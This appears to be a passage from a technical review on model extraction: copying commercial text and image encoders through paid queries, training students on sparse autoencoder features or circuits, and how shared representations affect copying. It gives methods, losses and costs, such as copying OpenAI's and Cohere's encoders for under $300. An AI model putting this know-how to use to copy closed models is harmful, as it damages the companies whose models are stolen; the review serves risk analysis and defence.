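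Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, found a similar pattern when they measured how often the copy and the teacher gave the same answer. When the copier used the teacher's own training images, agreement was 78.5% with vectors and 71.2% with labels. When the copier had only pictures of house numbers, agreement was 50.7% with vectors and 19.2% with labels. With STL-10 images as queries, a copy trained on vectors was 50.0% accurate, while one trained on a classifier's full probabilities was 35.9% accurate.

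The last comparison probably overstates how much a language model's last hidden state would add to its full logits. The image classifier turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so its customers don't get most of the information in the vector. A language model's full logits preserve almost all of its last hidden state. But outsiders who get only text, or the 20 most likely tokens, are in much the same position as the classifier's customers.

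### Training a student to return the same vector

In direct regression, the student learns to minimise the distance between its vector and the teacher's for each input, with a projector if the widths differ. This can work badly when the copier has few inputs. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, therefore added a second term:

L = (1/N) Σₓ [ d(T(x), S(x)) + λ · d(T(x), S(A(x))) ]

T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's vectors for image x, and d is the distance between two vectors. A(x) is a randomly altered version of the image, N is the number of images, and λ, set to 20, is the weight of the second term. The target for the altered image is the teacher's vector for the original, which works because self-supervised training has already taught the teacher to give both versions nearly the same vector. With 2,500 images and 100 passes through them, this takes 2,500 queries,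 while querying the teacher on every altered image as well would take 252,500.

The table shows how well a classifier built on each encoder recognised traffic signs. The teacher had trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 80.7% |
| No teacher, self-supervised training on the same 2,500 images | 0 | 71.4% |
| Direct regression | 2,500 | 51.5% |
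| With altered images, each sent to the teacher | 252,500 | 79.1% |
| With altered images and reused vectors | 2,500 | 79.2% |

Reusing the vectors did not reduce accuracy. But the student without a teacher already reached 71.4%, so the teacher's vectors added only about eight points, and direct regression did worse than training without a teacher. Reuse also depends on these image encoders giving similar vectors for slightly altered images. A language model's hidden states can change a great deal when one word changes, so someone copying them couldn't expect to get extra training examples this way without more queries.

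Liu and colleagues also treated the embeddings as logits and used ordinary logit distillation, which gave an accuracy of only 9.5%. The loss in logit distillation is designed for classifiers, and an embedding isn't a list of class scores.

Sha and colleagues instead used a contrastive loss like Tian and colleagues', but theirs also pushes apart the student's own vectors for different images. In one test, their copy agreed with its teacher 84.1% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a copy trained by direct regression. However, the regression baseline apparently used no altered images, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that adding them can make a big difference by itself.

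The best loss seems to depend on the data. Dziedzic and colleagues found that squared error tended to work better with few queries and contrastive losses with many. On text, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, compared a cosine loss with Sha and colleagues' contrastive loss at two temperatures. The cosine loss averaged 52.1 on six search tests, while the contrastive loss averaged 47.1 at one temperature and 21.2 at the other. Tamber and colleagues suggest that pushing vectors apart may do harm when many texts are similar. Cosine loss had done badly for Liu and colleagues because it ignores vector length, but this doesn't matter for OpenAI's and Cohere's vectors, which are all scaled to the same length.

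### What it cost to copy image encoders

Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's commercial encoder without knowing its design or training data. They also copied CLIP, an OpenAI encoder whose weights are public, as a stand-in for a large closed model. The table compares these copies with some made by Dziedzic and colleagues. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images.

| Study | Teacher | Queries | Test | Teacher's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
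|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | CIFAR-10 encoder | 9,000 | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | ImageNet encoder | 50,000 | CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 35.1% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | ImageNet encoder | 250,000 | CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 57.0% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | ImageNet encoder | 250,000 | Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP | 113,000 | Traffic signs | 80.5% | 74.5% |
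| Liu and colleagues | Clarifai | 5,000 | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 58.2% |

The queries for the Clarifai copy cost $16. Training and testing the classifiers for four tasks on Clarifai's own service cost $931.60, so a heavy customer could save money by copying the encoder first. The CLIP copy took 53.9 hours on one GPU, while OpenAI used about 256,000 GPU-hours to train the original. Sha and colleagues put the cost of copying a small encoder at about $12, including $10 for queries at an assumed price of $1 per thousand, compared with $55 to $61 for training one.

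All of these figures compare copying with training the original, so they don't give G.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. On Fashion-MNIST, the copy of the ImageNet encoder came within two points of the teacher. On CIFAR-100, it was 14 points behind, even though the copier had used about a fifth as many images as the teacher had trained on. Copying enough of an encoder for simple tasks seems much easier than copying its full range of abilities. A copier who wants the full range has to send very varied queries, and *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) describes a defence that uses this variety to identify and penalise copiers.

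High accuracy doesn't mean high fidelity either. On house numbers, one of Liu and colleagues' copies scored 77.0%, while its teacher scored 59.6%. They suspect the copy did better because their query images, which came from ImageNet, were more like house numbers than the teacher's training images were.

### Copying OpenAI's and Cohere's text encoders

Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, copied text encoders using as few as one query for every 40 examples in the original encoders' training data. Tamber and colleagues object that the copiers in this study knew the original encoders' architecture and training data, which customers of a commercial service usually don't.

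They therefore copied two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Their student models started from the public model BERT, in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Each student averaged its last hidden states and used a linear projector to match the teacher's embedding width, 3,072 for OpenAI and 1,024 for Cohere. The training texts were search queries and web passages from MS MARCO, a public data set.

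The table shows how well the smaller student searched for passages in the same collection. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages come first among the top ten results. The token counts are estimated from the companies' prices and Tamber and colleagues' total bill.

| Texts embedded | Teacher tokens | Copy of Cohere | Copy of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
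| 100,000 | About 7 million | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | About 30 million | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | About 640 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Original encoder | – | 71.1 | 71.7 |

At these prices, the queries for the first row cost about a dollar. The full set cost about $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere. Training the larger student on it took 268 hours on a rented graphics processor and cost about $198, bringing the total to under $300. Cohere had also published its embeddings of the MS MARCO passages, so a copier could have gotten much of the training data for free.

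The copies did less well on unfamiliar subjects. Averaged over 17 other collections, on topics from medicine to finance, the larger copy of Cohere's encoder scored 47.1 and the original 52.8. For OpenAI's encoder, the corresponding scores were 46.7 and 52.5. The Cohere copy scored 51.9 when it embedded only the search queries and the original embedded the passages, so its vectors were close enough to the original's for the two to work together, a stricter test than having similar scores.

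Tamber and colleagues think Cohere's encoder was easier to copy than OpenAI's because it probably started from a version of BERT, as their copy did. They infer this from its public tokenizer, its 512-token limit and the length of its vectors. If they are right, the shared starting point greatly reduced the data needed, since the copy of Cohere's encoder did better with 100,000 texts than the copy of OpenAI's did with 400,000. But OpenAI's vectors are three times as long, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

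Copiers can also combine teachers. A student that learned from both companies' vectors, joined end to end, averaged 57.7 on six tests. Students of the same size that learned from only one company's vectors scored 56.7 (Cohere) and 55.0 (OpenAI).

The copies show that the method works, but they weren't the best encoders of their size. Tamber and colleagues cite another team's embedding model, which also started from the smaller BERT. It scored 55.1 on a closely related set of search tests, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's encoder and 55.0 for Cohere's. So a developer could get about the same search quality from a BERT-sized model without copying anyone's encoder, much as with the pruned language models.

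Both encoders in this study date from 2024 or earlier, but *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still uses the study as its example of copying commercial embedding models. The 2024 results can't show whether newer encoders are easier or harder to copy. Newer encoders could be harder to copy if companies have followed Tamber and colleagues' advice to start from models that outsiders can't guess, or easier if public models have improved faster than commercial ones, because the student would start closer to its target.

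### What the student learns

An embedding model gives related texts similar vectors. A student that copies it learns which texts are related, and the search tests measure this. It doesn't learn to write, because the teacher doesn't predict next tokens. It probably learns little about reasoning either. A correct proof and the same proof with one wrong sign are about the same subject, so a good search encoder should give them similar vectors, but a model that learns to write proofs has to tell them apart.

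However, a vector can preserve a surprising amount of the text itself. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes Vec2Text, a 2023 method that reconstructs text from its embedding. It guesses the text, has the encoder embed the guess, and revises the wording to bring the two vectors closer. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies the same risk for current commercial services, and its researchers chose not to release their trained reconstruction models. Recovering text from a single vector makes it more plausible that hidden states could expose a frontier model's withheld reasoning, because they include a vector for every token.

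### How far the analogy goes

The experiments only partly support Zhao and colleagues, who cite encoder stealing as a threat to the foundations of modern language models. They show that a copier can learn from a closed model's vectors without access to the model's weights, design or training data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, images from a different source worked as well as the teacher's own training images. Tamber and colleagues needed only a linear projector to connect a BERT student to vectors from a very different encoder, so an unfamiliar coordinate system probably wouldn't stop someone from training on a frontier model's hidden states.

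An embedding is an encoder's entire output, so a student that returns the right vectors has finished copying the encoder. A student that has matched a middle layer of a language model still has to learn everything the later layers do. Copying an encoder is therefore closer to logit distillation with an unusually informative output than to hidden-layer distillation, and its success isn't evidence that access to a language model's middle layers would help much in copying it.

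The student's size also matters. BERT-sized models can match commercial encoders on search tests, so Tamber and colleagues' students were probably big enough to copy them. Someone copying a frontier model would almost certainly have to use a student much smaller than that model. Liu and colleagues found that the copy was less accurate than the original when the student's network was less powerful than the teacher's.

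The analogy could understate the risk in one respect, because hidden states can yield more data per token. Tamber and colleagues' largest OpenAI data set contained about 27 billion numbers, from some 640 million tokens. With hidden states 8,000 numbers wide, the 100-million-token research grant in the earlier example would give the researchers 800 billion numbers from a single layer, about 30 times as many from less than a sixth of the tokens. Many of those numbers would be redundant, so the useful difference must be smaller.

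Some encoders are closer to frontier models than BERT is. Tamber and colleagues note that developers have turned decoder-only language models into encoders, but could not tell what OpenAI's encoder was built from. If a company made an encoder from its flagship model, each embedding it sold would summarize that model's last layer. But the company would normally retrain the model for search first, which could remove much of the information the embeddings held about predicting the next word.

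## Sparse autoencoder features as a training target

Outside researchers who want to study a closed model may ask for its sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of its hidden states, because features are easier to interpret. A company might expect features to be safer to share, since only a few are active for any token. That depends on how much of the hidden state they preserve, and on whether the researchers also get the decoder, the half of the SAE that turns features back into a hidden state.

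### From hidden state to features and back

Suppose a model's hidden states have two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its SAE has four features.

| Feature | Activation | Direction in the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | ReLU(h₁ − 1) | (1, 0) |
| French | ReLU(h₂ − 1) | (0, 1) |
| Computer code | ReLU(−h₁ − 1) | (−1, 0) |
| A question | ReLU(−h₂ − 1) | (0, −1) |

The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results. If the hidden state is (5, −3), "legal text" has an activation of 4 and "a question" has 2, so the decoded vector is (4, −2). If it is (5, 0.5), only "legal text" is active and the decoded vector is (4, 0). The squared error for this second vector is 1.25, about 5% of its squared length, and includes a weak French component that the SAE dropped.

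Real dictionaries are much larger. For *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-410M, an open model with 1,024 numbers per hidden state. In one middle layer, about 218 features were active per token.

A copier could train a student on the decoded vector, using the hint loss with ĥ in place of h. They could also train it to predict the feature activations, here (4, 0, 0, 2), or only which features are active, which is a yes-or-no prediction for each feature. Even the list of active features can contain up to about 1,900 bits of information when 218 of 32,768 features are active.

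### With the decoder and without it

An outsider who has the features and the decoder can compute ĥ, the reconstructed hidden state, for every token. A company that releases both has therefore shared its model's hidden states, apart from the reconstruction error, so the earlier evidence on hidden-layer distillation applies almost unchanged.

Without the decoder, a copier can still train the student to predict when feature 8,213 is active, even if nobody outside the company knows what the feature stands for. But the copier loses the information about which features are close to each other. "French law" and "French novels" probably have similar directions in the decoder. Without those directions, the student is penalized as much for confusing the two as for confusing French law with Python.

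The code also has flaws that the decoder partly compensates for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes feature absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for numerical quantities may be inactive on dates because the SAE also has a feature for dates. A student trained on the code alone would learn that a date is not a number. This should matter less when the decoder is also used, because the direction for dates can include the direction for numbers.

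Predicting a large code also requires a large projector. A linear projector from a student's 4,000 numbers to a million features has four billion weights, as many as a small language model, while one to a teacher's 8,000-number hidden state has 32 million. A copier could shrink the projector by training on a subset of the features.

Keeping the decoder secret is therefore fairly weak protection, and it fails if the company has also released real hidden states for some of the same tokens. Each number in the hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of the features, so a copier could estimate the decoder's weights by least squares. This takes at least as many tokens as there are features, and more if some features are rarely active, but even the 100,000 tokens needed for 100,000 features is a tiny sample.

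Sharing only a few safety-relevant features reveals much less than sharing all of them. If researchers can read 50 features, each active on one token in a thousand, then knowing which are active gives them at most about 0.6 bits per token, far less than the text itself contains. These features could still be used to teach a model the skills they relate to. For example, a feature for security flaws in code effectively labels where the flaws are. The limit of 50 features also has to apply across all of a researcher's requests, because someone who could choose 50 new features each time could collect the activations of a million features on the same text in 20,000 requests.

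### What the reconstruction error measures

One way to judge how much capability the features hold is to replace a layer's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, run the later layers on them, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024 and expressed the result as the amount of training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. If the altered model only matches one trained with a tenth of the original's compute, the SAE has lost a great deal by a frontier company's standards.

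This result offers limited reassurance. Anyone with the features, the decoder and the later layers could predict text at least that well, so the test gives only a lower bound on the information in the features. A copier would usually have the features in addition to the model's text. A student much smaller than the teacher would also fall well short of it even without the SAE's error, so that error may not be what limits the student.

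Reconstruction error itself can also be misleading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that use sparse features to predict a feed-forward step's output from its input. It compared transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with the step's own neurons (its hidden units), keeping only the most active neurons for each token. Used directly, the neurons did badly on both reconstruction and predictions. With a single linear map trained to correct the output, they kept the model's predictions closer to the original than the transcoders did, although they still left much more of the variance unexplained.

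The same sparse code can be far more useful with a better decoder, and some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour. Similarly, Martin-Linares and Ling note that larger SAEs consistently reconstruct better but often plateau or get worse on downstream tasks.

### Students that trained on sparse codes

No published experiment appears to have trained one language model on another's SAE features. The closest precedent is from image classifiers. In *Knowledge Distillation By Sparse Representation Matching*, Tran, Gabbouj and Iosifidis (2021) rewrote the teacher's vector at each position as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. They trained the student to match which entry was strongest at each position and how strong each entry was on average over the whole image, because they considered reproducing the exact combinations too restrictive.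 The student used its own dictionary and did not need the teacher's. They then trained the student with ordinary logit distillation.

The table shows the accuracy of a randomly initialized ResNet-18 student with five training images per class. The last column gives the estimated number of images logit distillation would need to match the accuracy reached with sparse codes. The estimates are interpolated on a logarithmic scale.

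| Data set | Logit distillation | Hints | Sparse codes | Logit distillation, 10 images | Images logit distillation would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.2% | 48.3% | More than 10 |
| Birds | 25.5% | 26.5% | 34.7% | 40.6% | 7.6 |
| Cars | 11.4% | 12.4% | 26.6% | 35.4% | 7.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 14.6% | 13.7% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 8.2 |
| Faces | 10.7% | 11.5% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 9.9 |

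G is between 1.5 and 2 on four of the data sets and above 2 on the fifth. Sparse codes also beat the dense hints, which fits the idea that the codes strip out noise. But a student without the teacher's residual connections gained only one to five points over logit distillation.

In one of their checks on CIFAR-100, the student scored 67.6% without a teacher and 73.2% after learning the strongest entry at each position. When it learned only the averages over whole images, it scored 53.5%, even after logit distillation. If language models behave similarly, a company that reported average feature activity for a whole response would help a copier much less than one that reported features for each token.

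The nearest case in language models is a method for preventing a model from forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the model's hidden vectors on sample texts after each task. During training on the next task, it passes the stored and current vectors through the same SAE and penalises differences between the resulting codes. One term compares the overall direction of the two codes, and the other compares only the features that were active before, so the model can use the rest for new skills. On a sequence of eight tasks, the method reached an average accuracy of 52.7%, 2.3 points above the best published method, with 34% less forgetting.

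This supports using sparse features as a training target, but the "teacher" is the same model at an earlier stage, so one SAE fits both. Zhang and colleagues also stored dense vectors, and they used the feature values from before the ReLU because the zeros after it give no gradient. An outsider with only the values after the ReLU couldn't tell a feature that was barely inactive from one that was far from active.

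In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained one layer's features to predict the next layer's sparse code, again within one model. They first trained the features to predict the next layer's dense hidden state, then switched to the sparse target. A copier might need the same warm-up, which would require the decoder.

### Copying a circuit

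Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, small groups of a model's components that together do a particular job. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained students to match a teacher's circuit instead of whole layers or SAE features. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students were Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion. The two tasks were tracking which object is in which box and working out what a character in a story believes.

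They took the attention heads that earlier research or their own tests had identified as the circuit, and paired each student head with a teacher head. To do this, they disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with its average, then measured accuracy. They measured the loss from disabling a teacher head against the student's normal accuracy, which cancels out when the two losses are compared. The pairing therefore simply matches heads that leave the two models with about the same accuracy when disabled. The students then trained on

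L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

where L_task is the loss on the teacher's answers, the sum runs over the paired heads and λ is 0.5. Only the circuit's heads changed during training, 11% to 15% of the student's total.

| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 75% | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Logit distillation, all weights | 76% | 78% | 61% | 63% |
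| Answers and whole layers | 74% | 79% | 59% | 63% |
| Answers and paired heads | 77% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 58% | 63% | 49% | 49% |

The teacher scored 85% on boxes and 76% on beliefs. Matching the right heads beat logit distillation by one to four points, while matching random pairs of heads made the students worse than before training. This contrasts with the finding that reversing the order of layers hardly matters, perhaps because a head's output, unlike a layer's hidden state, holds only what that head adds.

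The student seems to have learned the mechanism itself. In the 1B model, the CKA between paired heads on the box task rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but only to 0.41 after training on answers alone. Haskins and Adams (2025) found in *Distilled Circuits* that students trained on outputs keep the teacher's broad behaviour but reorganise, compress and discard parts of its circuits.

Wadhwa and colleagues don't vary the amount of data, so G can't be calculated from their scores. Their 3B student's loss on the box task was nearly half the baseline's after 1,500 steps, which suggests faster learning, but the evidence is a single training curve. They say the method needs full access to the teacher, a known circuit and a student that already has a weak version of the skill. They also say standard distillation is still the right way to train a generally capable model. Finding the circuit requires changing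 the teacher's activations as it runs, which read access doesn't allow. A published map of a closed model's circuits would remove that obstacle, and someone who could read the right heads could then target one skill using a small part of the model's internals.

### Which parts of the teacher survive

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested which of a teacher's neurons a student recovers. The teacher was one feed-forward layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 neurons. The students were layers of the same type, trained to reproduce the teacher's dense output over about 330 million tokens. The paper does not describe copying any weights into them. A teacher neuron counted as recovered if some student neuron had closely matching input and output weights.

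| Student's neurons | Teacher's neurons recovered |
|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The widest student left 2.3% of the variance in the output unexplained, and the narrowest left 15.2%. This is a rare measurement of how well someone could rebuild a feed-forward step from its inputs and outputs, though it covers only one layer of a small model. The results also show that a student can reproduce most of a layer's output without most of its neurons. In the 2,560-neuron student, no neuron matched a teacher neuron that responds to opening brackets, but neurons for dashes, commas and digits together reproduced part of its effect.

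The neurons that disappeared were mostly those with weak or rare activity, and activity predicted recovery better as the student got narrower. Sarkar and Deka found a similar pattern in whole models trained on a teacher's probabilities. Using their minimum-width theorem, they estimate that a student an eighth as wide as Pythia-410M has room for about 3,400 of the teacher's 28,700 features. The losses were spread over thousands of rare, specific features, and simple classifiers could still detect six broad topics, such as legal or medical text, from the student's hidden states, with accuracy changing by an average of 1.3 points.

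SAE features could help a copier by giving rare concepts their own entries in the target, since these concepts would barely affect a squared error on the hidden state. But a student that is too narrow still can't represent them. The SAE may also have missed them, as it missed the trace of French in the toy example.

The stronger objection to the claim that sparse features remove noise is that training an SAE adds noise. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, features with a close match in the other run accounted for 30% of all activations with a dictionary of 32,000 features and only 14% with a million. Much of what a student model learned from these features would therefore reflect accidents of the dictionary's training. Martin-Linares and Ling also report that simple classifiers on raw activations often match or beat classifiers on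 SAE features when labelled data is available. Given the choice, a copier would therefore probably take the hidden states, and a company that shares only the features gives up somewhat less than one that shares the hidden states.

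## What similar representations mean for copying

How much a copier gains from a teacher's hidden states depends on how similar the student already is to the teacher. If two models represent information in the same way, a small map may be enough to convert one model's hidden states into the other's. But a student that already resembles the teacher may have little left to learn from it.

### The claim that capable models converge

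Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph of a running dog and a sentence about one are two shadows of the same event, so a good image model and a good text model should represent them alike. They expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive the convergence.

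Each model has its own coordinates, so the numbers two models compute can't be compared directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Huh and colleagues measure whether two models place similar inputs close together. One such measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the k texts closest to a given text in each model and calculates the share that appear in both lists. Suppose k is 2 and the text is a bread recipe. If one model's nearest texts are a cake recipe and an article on yeast, and the other's are the same cake recipe and an article on ovens, the overlap is one half. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) relies mainly on this measure. It describes model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable.

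Some measures can give high similarity scores to unrelated representations. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Dasgupta and Cohn turned into a training loss. For two sets of random vectors for the same n tokens, with d numbers in each vector, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 tokens, that is 0.09 for vectors of 100 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,000, so wide models can look alike by chance unless researchers compare far more tokens. The neighbour measure doesn't have this problem, since the overlap for random vectors of any width is only about k/n.

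*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a broader objection, suggesting that some of the reported alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. It also suggests that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes its own explanation of why embeddings align and calls the Platonic one unmotivated.

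Models may share structure because it reflects reality or because they trained on the same websites. A copier doesn't need to know the cause, but it affects which models should be similar. If the cause is mostly shared data, a frontier model that learned a skill from private data may have less in common with open models on that skill.

### Two opposite conclusions

Convergence can support the conclusion that copying from hidden states is cheap:

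1. Capable models arrange their hidden states in nearly the same way.
2. A simple map, such as a linear projector, can therefore convert the student's coordinates into the teacher's.
3. A simple map takes few examples to fit. If the student has 4,000 numbers per token, each number in the teacher's vector is a weighted sum with 4,000 weights and a constant, so without noise about 4,001 tokens determine the whole map.
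4. Once the coordinates match, any remaining difference is something the teacher represents and the student doesn't, so the hidden states show the student exactly what to learn.

It can also support the conclusion that such copying is pointless:

1. Capable models arrange their hidden states in nearly the same way.
2. A copier would start from a strong open model, which already has most of this arrangement.
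3. Ordinary training would take that model the rest of the way.
4. The teacher's hidden states therefore teach the student nothing that it wouldn't learn anyway.

The argument that a model can be copied with few tokens fails between its third and fourth steps. A few thousand tokens may be enough to fit the map, but the map can only translate what both models represent. The student's weights have to change before it can represent anything else, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of how many tokens that takes.

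Copying may still be worthwhile even if an open model would eventually reach the teacher's representation on its own, because it might need far more data and compute than the copier has. Hidden states that got it there sooner would reduce the amount needed, and G measures that kind of reduction.

Researchers could fit a linear map on ordinary text between the hidden states of a strong open student and a better teacher from a different company, then check how well the map works on problems that only the teacher can solve. A much worse fit on those problems would mean that the teacher's hidden states contain something the student lacks.

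They would then train copies of the student on several amounts of teacher output, with and without the teacher's hidden states. A control group would get hidden states from an open model no better than the student. If the control group did just as well, the copier would not need the teacher's hidden states. If the group with the teacher's hidden states reached the same score with far fewer tokens than both other groups, those hidden states would make copying much easier. No published study appears to have made this comparison, but researchers have tested several of the steps separately.

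### Linear maps between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the hidden states of a small language model A and a larger model B from the same family:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b, h_A ≈ h_B R + c

P, R, b and c are learned by minimising the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty when mapping a vector to the other model's coordinates and back doesn't recover the original. To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran text through the first part of one model, converted the hidden state, and let the remaining layers of the other model predict the next token. The table shows the average loss per token, where lower is better.

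| Family | Small model | Larger model | Small, then larger | Larger, then small | Larger, with its hidden state mapped to the small model and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The combined models can predict text, so the two models in each pair have a lot in common. But none predicted text better than the small model alone. The larger model's later layers couldn't make up for what the small model's early layers had failed to compute. This counts against the idea that aligning coordinates is most of what a copier has to do.

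The last column shows how much of the larger model's hidden state fits into the small model's coordinates. GPT-2 medium's loss is 0.30 lower than GPT-2 small's, and it rose by only 0.04 after the round trip. The larger Gemma model's loss rose by 0.30, more than its lead of 0.16 over the smaller one.

Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on 180,000 web texts, which is about 92 million tokens at 512 tokens per text. The texts for Gemma were shorter and came to about 23 million tokens. The 100-million-token research grant from the earlier example would cover either amount. They made two passes through the data and thought one was probably enough, but they didn't look for the smallest amount of data that works.

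They also moved steering vectors between the Gemma models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, in this case to make it answer in another language. The 9B model answered in German on 85% of prompts with its own vector and on 83% with one from the 2B model. For Greek, the figures were 87% and 4%. Transfer generally worked better for languages that are common on the web.

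SAEs had a similar problem. An SAE left 21% of the variance in the 2B model's hidden states unexplained, and 42% in the 9B model's after Chen and colleagues converted it. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a simple map is least likely to carry over the knowledge that sets a frontier model apart from an open one.

The models in each pair shared training data and a tokenizer, and Chen and colleagues did not test models from different families. The representations of a frontier model and another company's open model would probably be harder to align.

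### Translating embeddings without matched texts

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found similar geometry in text encoders from different families. They trained a network to translate one encoder's vectors into another's, although the two encoders had never embedded the same texts. They trained it to produce vectors that a second network couldn't tell from real ones, that could be translated back to the originals, and that kept the same similarities to each other. This is a bit like lining up two unlabelled maps of a country by the spacing of the towns.

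The table shows how the results depended on the number of vectors from the unfamiliar encoder. Jha and colleagues always used a million vectors from the target encoder. In the last column, a translation was correct only if the translated vector was closer to the right vector than to 8,191 others.

| Vectors from the unfamiliar encoder | Tokens, at 64 per text | Cosine similarity to the right vector | Right match |
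|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 million | 0.57 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 3.2 million | 0.74 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 6.4 million | 0.74 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 64 million | 0.75 | 92% |

Cosine similarity alone is misleading here. For the same pair of encoders, a standard matching method with access to the target vectors reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 but almost never found the correct match.

On Wikipedia-based text, the method found the right match 82% to 100% of the time for encoders built on different networks. On medical records, this fell to between 1% and 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, which OpenAI trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The encoders again seem to share geometry mostly for common material.

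Three of the encoders started from BERT, and their vectors were so similar that 99% to 100% matched correctly without translation. This fits Tamber and colleagues' suspicion that Cohere's encoder was easier to copy because it shared a starting point with their student model.

Someone with internal access wouldn't need this method, since they could send the teacher any text and get the matching vector. Encoders are also a favourable case because they are trained to place related texts close together, which pushes them towards similar geometry. A language model's middle layers have no such training objective. Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same objective and type of input.

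### What a narrower student can't hold

A student with shorter vectors than its teacher may be unable to match the teacher's representation even if it has the right map. Sarkar and Deka try to calculate the limit in their minimum-width theorem. The theorem relies on superposition, the idea that a model can store more features than its vectors have numbers by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few features are active at once. If a typical feature is inactive on a share α of tokens, they estimate that each number in the vector has room for

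g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))]

features. At α = 0.99, g is about 21.7. A student with d numbers per vector then holds at most d · g(α) of the teacher's features.

The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck. Later layers can't recover what the hidden layer has dropped, so the student's loss is at least

Σ Iᵢ E[xᵢ²]

where the sum runs over the dropped features, Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and E[xᵢ²] is its average squared activation. No training method can remove this loss, whether the student learns from text, probabilities or hidden states.

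The formula for g only makes sense for sparse features. As α approaches zero, features become always active and g grows without limit, but d numbers can represent only about d such features. Sarkar and Deka also don't prove that the theorem extends to networks with many layers, and a transformer could drop a feature at one layer and recompute it at another.

They first tested the theorem on tiny networks that compress 10, 20 or 40 input features into at most ten numbers and then rebuild them. Across 48 configurations, the predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranks students well. It is less clear how well the formula predicts the size of the loss. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, while the results section gives a mean percentage error of 93.9%, and both can be true only if a few predictions had very large errors.

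They applied the theorem to Pythia-410M. Their SAE's feature counts for one middle layer give a g of about 27, so a vector would need roughly 1,065 numbers to hold all the features, slightly more than the model's 1,024. They trained five students on the teacher's probabilities, each with the teacher's 24 layers but a different width.

| Numbers per vector | Teacher's features that fit | Remaining KL divergence per token |
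|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 |

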